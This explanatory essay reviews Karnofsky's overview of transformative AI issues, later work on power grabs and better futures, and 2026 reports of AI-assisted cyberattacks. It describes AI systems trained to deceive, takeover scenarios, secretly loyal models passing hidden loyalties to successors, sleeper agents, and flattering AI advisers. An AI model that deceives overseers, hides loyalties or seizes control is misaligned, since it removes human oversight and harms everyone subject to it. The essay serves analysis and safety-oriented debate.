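# Holden Karnofsky's overview of transformative AI issues beyond misalignment

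## What did Karnofsky list, and how did he choose it?

In January 2023 Holden Karnofsky published *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* on his blog, Cold Takes. Transformative AI is AI that speeds up science and technology enough to change society radically. Many of his earlier posts had dealt with one danger, that AI systems would pursue their own aims and take control from humans. This one lists six issues, with that danger still first.

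Karnofsky cofounded GiveWell, which looks for charities backed by good evidence, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is a cofounder and the president of the AI company Anthropic, and he joined the company in January 2025 (Mathews and Goldman, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, 2025). When Anthropic went public in November 2026, each cofounder's shares were worth about $20 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*, 2026). His ties to Anthropic are relevant because the post is partly about which companies should lead in AI.

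The post builds on a longer series from 2021, which Karnofsky summarises in *The "most important century" blog post series*. He argues there that economic growth was self-reinforcing for most of history: more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. In his example, eight people with eight units of food have eight ideas, each of which multiplies the food supply by 1.5. The result is 205 units, enough for 205 people, who then have 205 ideas. This loop ended a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources made people richer instead of more numerous.

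AI that can do research would restore the feedback loop between resources and ideas, since extra resources would go toward more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Karnofsky calls such AI PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". If innovation is fully automated, standard growth models give infinite productivity within this century. That can't happen (he points out that the galaxy doesn't have enough atoms to sustain even today's growth rate for another 10,000 years), but he takes the possibility of a very sharp acceleration seriously. In the 2023 post, he suggests that AI could bring hundreds of years of progress in a few months or less. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, another part of the series, he estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

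### The test for inclusion

Karnofsky starts from a view he disagrees with, that AI will mainly let people do what they would have done anyway, good and bad, only faster. On this view, nobody needs to prepare for AI in particular, because strange things were always going to happen as technology advanced, and many of them are easier to deal with when they arrive than to predict.

He partly agrees with this, since he thinks it would be a mistake to try to list and prepare for everything that faster science might bring. So he asks what transformative AI changes about today's priorities besides making the future arrive sooner. He lists an issue if he can imagine the future turning out dramatically and lastingly different depending on how people handle the arrival of transformative AI, so that the right steps beforehand could make that difference. A wave of layoffs that passes in a few years would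 fail this test, as would a serious problem that people could fix just as well later.

In *Cold Takes on AI*, a guide to his own posts, Karnofsky explains that he generally favours technological progress but doesn't think anyone can count on society adapting to AI along the way, because the pace AI could bring has no precedent. The 2023 post doesn't argue this point separately, so its six issues have to serve as the argument. Most of them involve uneven change, whereas "the same future, just sooner" would be a fair description only if everything sped up together. One country may get powerful AI before the others, one use of AI may mature before another, and technology may change much faster than laws and morals.

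In an appendix, Karnofsky considers how good the merely sped-up future would be. He guesses that average quality of life would more likely be better than today's than worse, though he is "very far from confident". He cites two centuries of falling hunger, disease and violence, and the possibility that a rich enough civilisation could give everyone a good life at little cost. His reasons for doubt are that one person or a small coalition might rule the whole world, or that competition might be so fierce that the winners are organisations whose workers have no leisure. The guess explains why his list is mostly about avoiding disasters and hardly at all about designing an ideal society.

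### Misaligned AI

Misaligned AI is AI with aims that its developers did not intend. Karnofsky discusses it briefly because he has covered it at length elsewhere. He writes that without AI, the main question about the long-run future would be how humans treat each other, but AI might mean that humans no longer determine what happens.

Karnofsky starts from the premise that developers train AI systems essentially by trial and error. If they keep doing this until the systems are very powerful, he expects the systems to end up aiming for particular states of the world, much as a chess program aims for checkmate. Those states will differ from the ones developers intended because the training signal is inaccurate. When developers are wrong about a question, they reward the system for giving the wrong answer and so unintentionally train it to deceive. If a system has both unintended aims and enough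 power to defeat humanity, disaster follows by default. Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean taking control of the world and keeping humans out of the way, and he leaves open whether that would involve killing them.

The argument doesn't require superhuman intelligence either. In one version, a system far smarter than people hacks software across the world, manipulates human psychology and develops new weapons. In the other, AI systems are only about as capable as humans, but businesses deploy them throughout the economy, they copy themselves, and eventually they outnumber people or control more resources. Karnofsky notes that if either happened, the remaining five issues would seem irrelevant.

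### Power imbalances

If AI can deliver centuries of progress in months, then whoever builds it a few months early could have technology effectively hundreds of years ahead of everyone else's. Karnofsky compares this to the period when a few smallish European states took over much of the world. Of the six issues, this one depends most on how fast progress accelerates. If AI instead packed a century of progress into a decade, a three-month lead would amount to two and a half years of technology, a far less decisive advantage.

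One response Karnofsky considers is for countries to strike deals in advance. For example, two equally matched powers might agree to share resources and territory whatever happens, and so avoid a winner-take-all contest. His earlier essay, *How to make the best of the most important century?*, gives a stranger example, in which each country or each person may create a set number of digital people (simulated humans) within an assigned region of space. He says he doesn't know what such agreements would look like or whether anyone could enforce them.

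The other response is to help a particular country or coalition get there first. Karnofsky calls this the "competition" frame, because it focuses on who makes the key decisions. He contrasts it with the "caution" frame, which focuses on avoiding an outcome that is bad for everyone, such as a takeover by misaligned AI after a rushed development race. Someone thinking about competition may want to speed up a favoured country's AI projects, while someone thinking about caution will usually want to avoid haste. Karnofsky gives weight to both frames but worries that competition comes too naturally, since people enjoy helping the good guys win and are overconfident about who the good guys are.

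Writers on AI now usually call this subject "power concentration", meaning that a small group or a single country uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. The term matches Karnofsky's heading closely but not exactly, because his main text is about imbalances between countries and coalitions. He addresses a small group seizing power inside a country only indirectly, in the appendix's remarks on authoritarian rule.

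Under the same heading he raises the opposite danger, that powerful AI spreads too widely and too quickly. He draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019), which holds, roughly, that at some level of technology civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation if it remains in a "semi-anarchic" condition. In that condition, which is more or less the present one, no authority can reliably stop every state or individual from doing something catastrophic. Bostrom describes several routes to devastation, including weapons that reward whoever strikes first and profitable processes with ruinous side effects. Karnofsky uses only the example of do-it-yourself biology tools that would let anybody with basic training kill millions. He concludes that it could be important to keep AI from spreading before people have assessed the risks of wide access.

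The concern that people could use AI to cause great harm, for instance by making weapons, later became known as "misuse." Preventing misuse can conflict with preventing power concentration, because restricting access to the most capable systems makes misuse harder but also leaves fewer people in control of them. Karnofsky puts both dangers under one heading without saying how to balance them.

### Early applications of AI

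AI may become good at some tasks well before it can speed up science in general, and the order could matter. Karnofsky gives the example of persuasion, where AI systems might by default soon become powerful tools for manipulating people and cause widespread social dysfunction before they bring any scientific boom. With effort, people might instead steer early systems towards education and truth-seeking. He suggests mapping out such possibilities now and pushing for the better uses to come first.

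This entry is the shortest on the list, at two paragraphs. The test of durability is also hardest to apply here, because Karnofsky doesn't explain why a bad start would last. One possible reason is that a society that can no longer agree on facts will probably handle the other five issues badly too. Later writers call the subject "societal epistemics", which means how well a society forms true beliefs and makes decisions. That term covers more than persuasion and isn't limited to the early period Karnofsky had in mind.

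### New life forms

Karnofsky uses "new life forms" to mean both AI systems and "digital people", computer simulations of specific humans that react to a virtual environment just as the originals would. Many writers now use "digital minds" for both. He has argued elsewhere that digital people would probably be conscious and would deserve human rights. They would also differ from biological people in ways that existing law does not address, since anyone with the right computers could copy them or run them much faster than a human brain.

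Voting is his clearest case. If a digital person can quickly turn into billions of copies, and every copy has a vote, elections stop working. He asks whether to restrict copying, restrict the vote, or do something else. He also asks how to decide which systems should have rights, whether the law should forbid creating beings that will predictably suffer a lot, and how much suffering is too much. Another question concerns building minds that reliably support one party or view. Someone might create billions of AI systems or digital people with capabilities and experiences comparable to a human's, all engineered to promote communism, say, or libertarianism. If those minds could replicate themselves, they could drastically change the future.

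Apart from misaligned AI, digital people present the strongest case for durability on the list. They need not age or die, and whoever controls their virtual environment could program it to reset the whole community to an earlier state if the wrong person came to power or the dominant religion changed. Karnofsky finds this disturbing, but adds that the same stability could permanently protect particular human rights. He advises settling good principles before the new minds start to multiply.

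Part of this subject is now called "AI welfare", which covers whether AI systems can be harmed or benefited and how people should then treat them. It includes Karnofsky's questions about suffering and rights, but not those about votes and engineered loyalties, because these would arise even if the systems felt nothing and have at least as much to do with power as with welfare.

### Persistent policies and norms

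Karnofsky suggests that some features of a society may survive even very rapid technological change, because ethical attitudes may change more slowly than technology. For example, how well an advanced civilisation treats animals might depend on how strongly the society protected them before an explosion of progress. He thinks something similar could be true of religious values, or of social liberalism and conservatism. If so, it would be worth finding the policies and norms most likely to last and improving them before transformative AI arrives. He cites no historical evidence for this possibility.

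Karnofsky's concrete example is a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, working or not). If AI is going to cause high and lasting unemployment, governments might do well to set one up today, provided that this is easier now than later. But he isn't sure that lasting unemployment will be a big problem, and he doesn't see why the policy would be easier to pass before the unemployment starts.

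Karnofsky argues for the first doubt at greater length in *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*. If AI replaced every truck driver in the United States, over three million people would lose their jobs, but he expects that they would find others, as displaced workers have through centuries of automation. They would be out of work for good only if AI beat them at essentially every task with economic value, including care work, where people want human contact, and intricate physical jobs, where robots lag behind software. AI that can do the work of scientists and engineers might not need those skills, so it could well arrive before AI that causes permanent unemployment. On this argument, basic income addresses a problem that may arise only after much larger ones.

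He also worries, more generally, that it is very hard to design and pass any policy today that will reliably make things better in a radically different world. This worry applies to nearly everything under this heading.

### Slowing development

The last entry is more a possible remedy for several of the others than a problem itself. If the trouble comes from power shifting suddenly and from some parts of society changing much faster than the rest, one answer is to avoid such a dramatic acceleration. Karnofsky allows that society may not be able to adapt well to rapid, radical advances. But every company and government has an incentive to move quickly, or at least not to fall far behind, so slowing down would take coordinated agreements or regulation.

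In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky had written that the extra time could allow more research on avoiding misaligned AI and more work on trust between rival powers. In the best case, it would also allow a long period of reflection, in which humanity put off irreversible steps until people had reached a fair compromise about what they wanted from the future. He was unsure whether such a process could work at all.

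### What he leaves out

Karnofsky warns at the start of the 2023 post that his discussion will be "very unsatisfying". He writes that many of the issues have had almost no attention and that there are surely others he hasn't thought of. Near the end he guesses that he has "only scratched the surface". He is also unsure about the six issues he does list, and doubts that anyone can yet say with confidence which digital beings should have rights or which uses of AI should come first.

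Karnofsky's 2023 list has no heading for at least one risk he had raised earlier, war between major powers, which appears only in the background of his remarks on deals and races. In his 2021 series, he had warned that rival powers with advanced AI might race to expand or attack one another early, out of fear that the other side would lock in its rule for good.

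## Why did he still put misaligned AI first, and can the other problems wait?

Karnofsky put misaligned AI first partly because he thinks the danger is large and partly because he is unsure what anyone should aim for on the other issues. In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, he writes that people today can hardly know what would be good for such a changed world. He wishes more people were thinking about digital minds, the early uses of AI and lasting policies, but he doubts that any specific goal chosen now in those areas would turn out to be a good one.

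### The two goals he trusts

He is confident that it would be bad if AI systems defeated humanity to pursue their own goals, and that it would be good if good decision-makers made the key decisions. These two very broad ideas are his "caution" and "competition" frames, respectively, so misaligned AI and power imbalances are the only two of the six issues where he is confident about what to aim for.

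The second goal is difficult because it is hard to tell who the good decision-makers are. Karnofsky has seen two rival companies each say it is helping the world by trying to build transformative AI before the other. People's actions today are little guide to what they would do with enormous power. He finds it easier to choose between countries, since non-authoritarian ones would arguably do better than authoritarian ones. Even so, in 2023 he was nervous that some people were acting on this by telling US policymakers how important AI is. He expected policymakers to focus on winning and ignore caution. They might then set up a national project that raced ahead carelessly and provoked other governments into starting their own. This might not even help the United States lead, because other countries might find it easier to mobilise huge sums of public money.

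Karnofsky gives three reasons for concentrating on misaligned AI. He thinks it is likely by default and hard to prevent, and that the odds of avoiding it improve as more people understand the risk. He also thinks people give the risk too little weight compared with the simpler hope that someone they like will build powerful AI first.

These reasons roughly match a common way of comparing problems by importance (how big the problem is), tractability (how much extra work would help) and neglectedness (how little work it gets). The third reason is the weakest, because there he compares misalignment only with competition. Digital minds and societal epistemics were getting less attention than either, so they would rank higher on neglectedness. He puts them lower on his list mainly because he is unsure which goals to pursue.

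Two years earlier, in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, he had also ranked the ways the transition could go. He put misaligned AI as the worst, followed by a world in which rival powers with very advanced technology compete furiously or go to war. He added in a footnote that the second outcome could be worse than the first if power went to people who deliberately inflict suffering.

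### His test of trust

Karnofsky does suggest one way to recognise good decision-makers. People and companies arguably deserve more trust if they are willing to hurt their own chances of leading in order to help everyone avoid a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He compares this to the judgment of Solomon, in which two women claim the same baby, the king proposes to cut it in half, and the true mother gives up her claim to save it.

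His own employer has since made the test hard to apply. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company thinks it needs as its models become more capable. Many readers took earlier versions to mean that Anthropic would stop developing AI, alone if necessary, whenever it lacked those safeguards. In February 2026 the company moved away from that implied commitment. Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that some rivals not far behind would see a pause by one company as an opportunity. He also writes that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement, because staff knew that declaring a model too capable could severely damage the company.

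Karnofsky had made a similar argument in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who considers AI extremely dangerous stayed away from AI companies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one critic of the policy change, treats it as a matter of trust and asks to what extent Anthropic broke its promises.

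Strictly speaking, Anthropic hasn't failed the 2023 test, under which companies get credit for sacrifices that make everyone safer. Karnofsky argues that this sacrifice wouldn't make everyone safer. But if he is right, the test is of little use, because cautious and merely ambitious companies would both stay in the race, and outsiders couldn't tell them apart. His household's large stake in Anthropic is another reason for outsiders not to rely on his word. The episode supports his original point that good decision-makers are hard to identify, at his own company as much as at any other.

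### Is avoiding catastrophe enough?

The ranking also depends on a premise in the post's appendix. Karnofsky is broadly comfortable with trying to prevent anything too catastrophic because he assumes the resulting future is "reasonably likely (though far from assured!) to be good". If he is wrong, people could prevent an AI takeover and still lose most of what the future might have offered.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks this is the more likely outcome. His essay series *Better Futures* (2025), partly written with Fin Moorhouse, separates two ways to improve the future. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe this century that would destroy nearly all the future's value, such as extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. "Flourishing" is how good the future would be on average if people avoid such a catastrophe, as a share of the best that humanity could feasibly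 achieve. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) multiplies the two to approximate the expected value of the future.

In MacAskill's main example, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10% of the best one, a gain of 2%. Raising Flourishing to 100% instead would add 90 points of value in the 80% of cases where humanity survives, a gain of 72%, which is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views.

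MacAskill argues that Flourishing could be this low because even a society most people would call a utopia, much like today's but rich and without its obvious flaws, could fall far short of the best feasible future. One reason is that value may depend on several things at once, so that failing at one spoils the rest. As an invented example, if a future's value were the product of five factors and society got each of them 60% right, the result would be worth only about 8% of the maximum.

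Karnofsky asks whether average quality of life will be better than it is today, while MacAskill compares the future with the best one possible, so they don't directly contradict each other. Life could improve enormously and the future could still be less than a tenth as good as the best one. How much this matters depends on how much better the best futures would be than a world of free, healthy and happy people, which is a moral question. If someone thinks such a world already achieves 90% of what is possible and keeps Surviving at 80%, MacAskill's formula gives a very different answer, in which eliminating catastrophe would be worth more than twice as much as perfecting the futures in which humanity survives.

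The rarity of great futures among possible ones also doesn't by itself justify a low figure for Flourishing. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet flying machines are common because engineers aim for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse are pessimistic, however, about whether future people will agree on the best outcomes and aim for them.

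MacAskill says the strongest argument against his view is that nobody knows how tractable this work is. He therefore claims only that it is roughly comparable in priority to preventing catastrophe. This conclusion is much weaker than the factor of 36 might suggest, because that factor compares complete solutions to both problems, and nobody can offer either.

MacAskill has a partial answer to Karnofsky's doubt about choosing goals. He agrees that committing to a particular vision of the future now would be a great mistake, and proposes aiming instead for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. In viatopia, the risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. Nobody would need to know today which digital minds should vote. But the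 goal is about as broad as Karnofsky's wish for good decision-makers, and people would still have to judge which practical steps lead towards it.

### The deferral argument

Another argument for working only on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) is that the other problems can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* in order to answer it. On this argument, if superintelligent AI is badly misaligned, it will take over and the other problems won't matter, and if it is aligned, people can use it to solve them.

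Karnofsky worries that people don't know what to aim for, and he doesn't argue that AI will sort this out later. In an interview excerpt in 80,000 Hours' *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*, he rejects the idea that once people have aligned AI there is "nothing else really worth worrying about".

The deferral argument holds for some problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon make the search for new drugs much faster, doing it by hand today helps mainly in the years before that happens. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology until later, because they expect it to arrive late in the process, when much better help will be available.

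For other problems, the harm may arrive before the remedy. AI could become very persuasive before it becomes good at finding ways to protect people from persuasion. Nobody can predict the order in which AI will acquire its abilities, so for each problem there is some chance that AI will worsen it before helping to solve it. Attempts by people to seize power are an especially clear case. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI systems would find a takeover easier with the help of willing humans who already have some power, so a human power grab could come before a takeover by AI alone. If it succeeded, a later superintelligence would not restore the balance, because the people who had seized power would control it.

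Agreements and institutions also take time. Even with excellent AI advisers, the world's governments might be unable to agree on a form of global governance within a month. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a Covid vaccine's approval in the United States. A key advisory meeting took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' public notice. They also imagine the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

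Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it, so each could agree in advance to share if it came out ahead. Once one side has superintelligence, that side no longer has this reason to agree. Similarly, within a country, nearly everyone might support limits on any small group's power until it becomes clear who would be in that group.

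People's expectations about the other problems affect their behaviour long before superintelligence exists. Those who believe there are broadly acceptable solutions have a reason to join a coalition that will secure one, while those who have no idea what is coming may try to gain power for themselves to have some control over it. Putting off work on these problems could therefore encourage the kind of race Karnofsky fears, which would also make misaligned AI more likely.

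Early work can also change what AI help is available later and who gets it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that procurement rules or worries about data privacy could keep political leaders from using advanced AI at a crucial moment. AI advisers might also flatter the leaders who consult them, or be available to only a few people. People can start on all of these problems now. They can also prepare for alignment to fail, for example by asking whether some kinds of misaligned AI would be less bad than others. That possibility is missing from the deferral argument, in which everything else is irrelevant after a takeover.

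These replies show that some of the other problems can't wait, but they don't fully answer Karnofsky. An early agreement on digital minds is useful only if its terms are good, and he doubts that anyone knows what good terms would be. The replies are more convincing for measures that keep options open. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, so that people could first use AI to help them think about how to govern space.

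### A worked comparison

Suppose the value of one more year of work on a problem equals the stakes times tractability, divided by the years of work already done. Dividing by past work reflects the idea that people do the most useful things first. Under this rule, doubling the total work on a problem gives the same benefit whether the total goes from 10 years to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

One of the neglected problems is that human deliberation might go permanently wrong, for instance because powerful persuasion stops people from correcting their mistakes. Rough estimates from 2023 suggest that at least 10% of the future's value is at stake and that people had spent under 10 person-years on the problem, counting only work that assumed very fast technological progress. The alignment figures used for comparison are invented: 20% of the future's value, 3,000 person-years of past work and a tractability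 of 1.

| | Stakes | Years already worked | Value of one more year, before adjusting for tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (invented figures) | 20% | 3,000 | 0.0067% |
| Deliberation, after 10 years of work | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| Deliberation, after 500 years of work | 10% | 500 | 0.02% |

If 10 person-years have already gone into deliberation, another person-year there is worth more than another on alignment unless deliberation is over 150 times less tractable. After 500 person-years, which a field of 100 people would complete in about five years, that threshold falls to 3 times. So the calculation supports sending the first few dozen people to a neglected problem, but gives much weaker support for sending the next few hundred.

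The formula also assumes that work on a problem helps. Karnofsky's doubt about this is more serious than a concern about low tractability, because a campaign for the wrong rules on digital minds could do harm, and neglectedness wouldn't make it worth running. The first years of work would therefore have to go largely into research, rather than advocacy, to find out which goals are sound and whether anyone can advance them. He said in 2023 that he wanted more of this research.

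### What if takeover is very likely?

Some readers of MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper object that the risk of AI takeover outweighs everything else. They argue that nobody has shown that people can align or control a superintelligence, and that most of the other challenges assume humans will still be in charge. One critic puts the chance of takeover at about 90% and concludes that the priority should be to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

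People who have studied the question disagree widely about that probability. In his 2021 series, Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Some respondents thought there was less than a 5% chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future, while others put it above 95%. In the excerpt that 80,000 Hours published, Karnofsky also says it's really unclear that everyone would die even if misaligned AI took over, since leaving humans a nice life on one planet would require very little from AI systems expanding through the galaxy.

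But if the 90% figure is right, the stakes for alignment in the comparison above rise from 20% to 90%. Deliberation then matters only in the one case in ten where humans keep control, so its stakes fall from 10% of the future's value to 1%. After 10 years of work on deliberation, the break-even factor drops from 150 to about 3. After 500 years, alignment work is worth 15 times as much if the two problems are equally tractable. A very high risk of takeover therefore removes most of the case for working on the neglected problem, though perhaps not for the first few people to do so.

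The objection also doesn't apply equally to all the other problems. A group of people could seize power with AI well short of superintelligence, so that danger doesn't depend on humanity first solving alignment. And if aligning superintelligence is impossible, as some of these critics suspect, then research on how to do it is also a poor use of effort. The most valuable work would then be getting rival companies and governments to stop, which would require the kind of early agreement between powers that MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend for other reasons.

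## What has been learned about the listed problems since 2023?

### Power grabs within a country

Karnofsky's 2023 post is mostly about one country or coalition pulling ahead of the rest. He only touched on the danger that a few people could use AI to take over their own country, even an established democracy, but later work looks at it more closely. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that can replace these people removes that check.

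The report considers AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Such AI might be openly loyal to a leader. In one example, a military rushes to buy AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never decide which takes priority. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders, perhaps including ones that enable a coup.

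AI systems might also have secret loyalties, appearing to behave as intended while covertly serving one person. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk here. A chief executive could replace staff with obedient AI systems and tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would then do the same to the one after it, until systems with the hidden loyalty were running military equipment. No other human would need to know. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Those demonstrations don't show that one generation of models could pass a hidden loyalty on to the next, which this scenario requires.

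Finally, a few executives or officials might have exclusive access to the best AI. Forethought estimates that one project could run 1 to 10 billion AI systems by 2030 if each needs no more computation than a human brain. They would work about five times as many hours as people, so they would equal 5 to 50 billion human workers.

The danger of a coup staged with AI exists whether or not alignment succeeds. Developers who can align AI can align it to themselves. If they fail to align it and don't notice, a coup might succeed only until the AI systems turned on its leaders. Anyone who stages a coup with AI also has to trust AI systems to use force, with few humans left to keep them in check, so an attempt could lead to the AI takeover that Karnofsky puts first.

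Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, describes how AI could concentrate power even if nobody stages a coup. A company with a monopoly on the best AI might outgrow the rest of the world until it held more than 99% of all resources. Governments that got most of their revenue from AI companies would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they no longer needed. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes a scenario in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

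The experts Hadshar consulted disagree about which of these routes matters most. Among people who mainly fear a deliberate seizure of power, some picture the head of an AI company seizing it and others a head of state. Some worry only about rule by one person or a handful, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. These disagreements matter in practice because closer government oversight of AI companies, for example, would make a coup by an executive harder but might make one by officials easier.

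Hadshar also considers the case for letting power concentrate. A single AI developer would have no competitive pressure to skimp on safety, and fewer people would have access to dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky left this conflict open in 2023. Hadshar answers that the struggle to become the single developer could itself be dangerous, and that some measures help with several risks at once. For instance, auditing models for hidden goals makes tampering harder for both humans and AI systems. She is more worried that campaigns against power grabs could backfire by giving ambitious people ideas or persuading them that a rival is about to move. In 2025 she knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem and one public grant programme, worth $4 million.

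Karnofsky has moved towards this view. In his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people in his circles had been "just a little over focused" on misalignment. He guessed that a human takeover is less likely than an AI takeover, though maybe not by much, and would probably be at least as bad, because humans seem more likely to be vindictive or to want others to suffer. He still considered misalignment the bigger risk, but the gap he describes is small. For example, the two risks would be equal if a human takeover were two-thirds as likely and 1.5 times as bad.

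As a remedy, Karnofsky also suggested that nobody at an AI company, including the chief executive, should be able to train a model without first showing someone else the data and the plan. He was less sure how far AI systems should go in resisting plots. Anyone who wants to do something terrible on a large scale today needs helpers, any of whom might have a conscience and report them. Karnofsky didn't want to lose that protection, but an AI that reported its users would sometimes report innocent ones. He suggested starting with AI that refuses to break the law.

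So far the case rests on argument, because all of Forethought's mechanisms require AI much more capable than what existed in April 2025. But the work partly answers Karnofsky's doubt about choosing goals. Hardly anyone would defend secretly loyal armies, even though people may not know what rights digital minds should have, and Hadshar points out that most people in power would lose if a rival seized control.

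### Cyberattacks

Karnofsky's example of misuse in 2023 was homemade biological weapons. AI companies' safety policies usually cover hacking too, but in July 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that it worried him least of the four risks such policies tend to list. He had worked with researchers who collected every case of serious harm from cyberattacks they could find, and he didn't find the list very compelling. When hackers shut down a water plant or a power station, staff generally restart it by hand within a few hours. Physical attacks on infrastructure have done much more damage, and he found even Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine underwhelming.

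He took ordinary cybercrime, such as emailing a company a fake invoice, more seriously, but expected AI to increase it gradually. If attacks got worse, people could adopt defences they now avoid as a nuisance, such as stricter authentication or keeping more systems offline. AI companies could also give security researchers early access to models that are good at finding flaws. He thought attacks might become more frequent, but that no single attack was likely to be catastrophic.

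Evidence from 2026 supports the first half of that forecast. In August, US agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers, devices that run pumps and monitor processes in the energy, water and farming industries. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the hackers were still looking for exposed devices and developing their tools.

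For a while, defenders seemed to be benefiting from AI at least as much as attackers. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and attacks had not yet risen comparably (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched over a thousand in a month. Experts still hadn't seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

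Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The rise had apparently begun before officials could see it. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the tools involved, which security professionals originally designed to test their clients' defences. These tools direct AI agents to search a target exhaustively, learn from failed attempts and keep going at little cost. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission.

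The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness. Their tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get, and were noisy enough to detect easily. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. This fits Karnofsky's claim that good defences exist, but it weakens his expectation that people would adopt the inconvenient ones once attacks got worse, because many organisations hadn't done even the basics when the attacks arrived. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, had warned in September that AI would favour attackers for now, because automated defences weren't mature enough to keep up.

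On 5 December the FBI said that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It didn't identify the attackers or the US agencies affected (Skinner 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). None of these accounts describes a catastrophe of the kind Karnofsky considered unlikely.

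His view of attacks on infrastructure may not hold for much longer, though. He argued that a catastrophic attack would need AI to stand in for a whole team of specialists, and that by then there would be "bigger fish to fry". On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking range at Britain's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no planted flaws. The result suggests that the skills he thought distant are arriving, although a test range isn't a working power grid. He may still be right that there would be more pressing problems by then, since AI that can do this can probably do much else.

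Most cyberattacks would fail Karnofsky's 2023 test for inclusion, because societies recover from them. The NCSC's findings are more relevant to his warning about AI spreading too widely, too quickly. The agency attributes the low cost of the attacks largely to freely available hacking tools, used with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. If tools for making biological weapons spread in the same way, the consequences could be far worse. Karnofsky said that most of his reasons for discounting cyberattacks don't apply to bioweapons, and deaths from a pandemic can't be reversed.

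### Persuasion and trusted advisers

In 2023 Karnofsky's example of a harmful early use of AI was persuasion. By July 2025 he was unconvinced by one version of that fear, in which AI finds the right words to make strangers believe or do almost anything. He told 80,000 Hours that a million extra persuasion experts would achieve very little, whereas a million extra scientists would speed up a field a great deal. Political campaigns spend huge sums trying to change votes, but researchers rarely find large effects. The methods that work are simple, such as highlighting issues on which voters already agree with the candidate.

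Some experiments find that AI changes people's stated views as effectively as the best human persuaders. Karnofsky suspected that many of them ask about subjects people haven't thought about, don't care about and won't act on. Changing a vote or a habit is much harder. He said he might be wrong and hoped that tests of AI's political persuasiveness would give early warning.

His evidence is mostly about strangers trying to win over voters, but AI can also mislead people in ways that don't require a message that persuades millions. Hadshar uses the term "epistemic interference" for anything that erodes people's ability to understand what is happening and act together in their own interests. People may come to depend on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, whether by design or because nobody checked. AI companies may keep their most important work secret, or events may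 move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. Someone could also target individual members of Congress with offers of money and superhuman help with re-election.

Hadshar's account also suggests why a bad start with early AI might do lasting damage. If people can't tell that someone is accumulating power, they can't organise to stop it, and after a successful power grab it may be too late. She considers this the least studied of her three routes, and isn't sure that her list includes the right factors.

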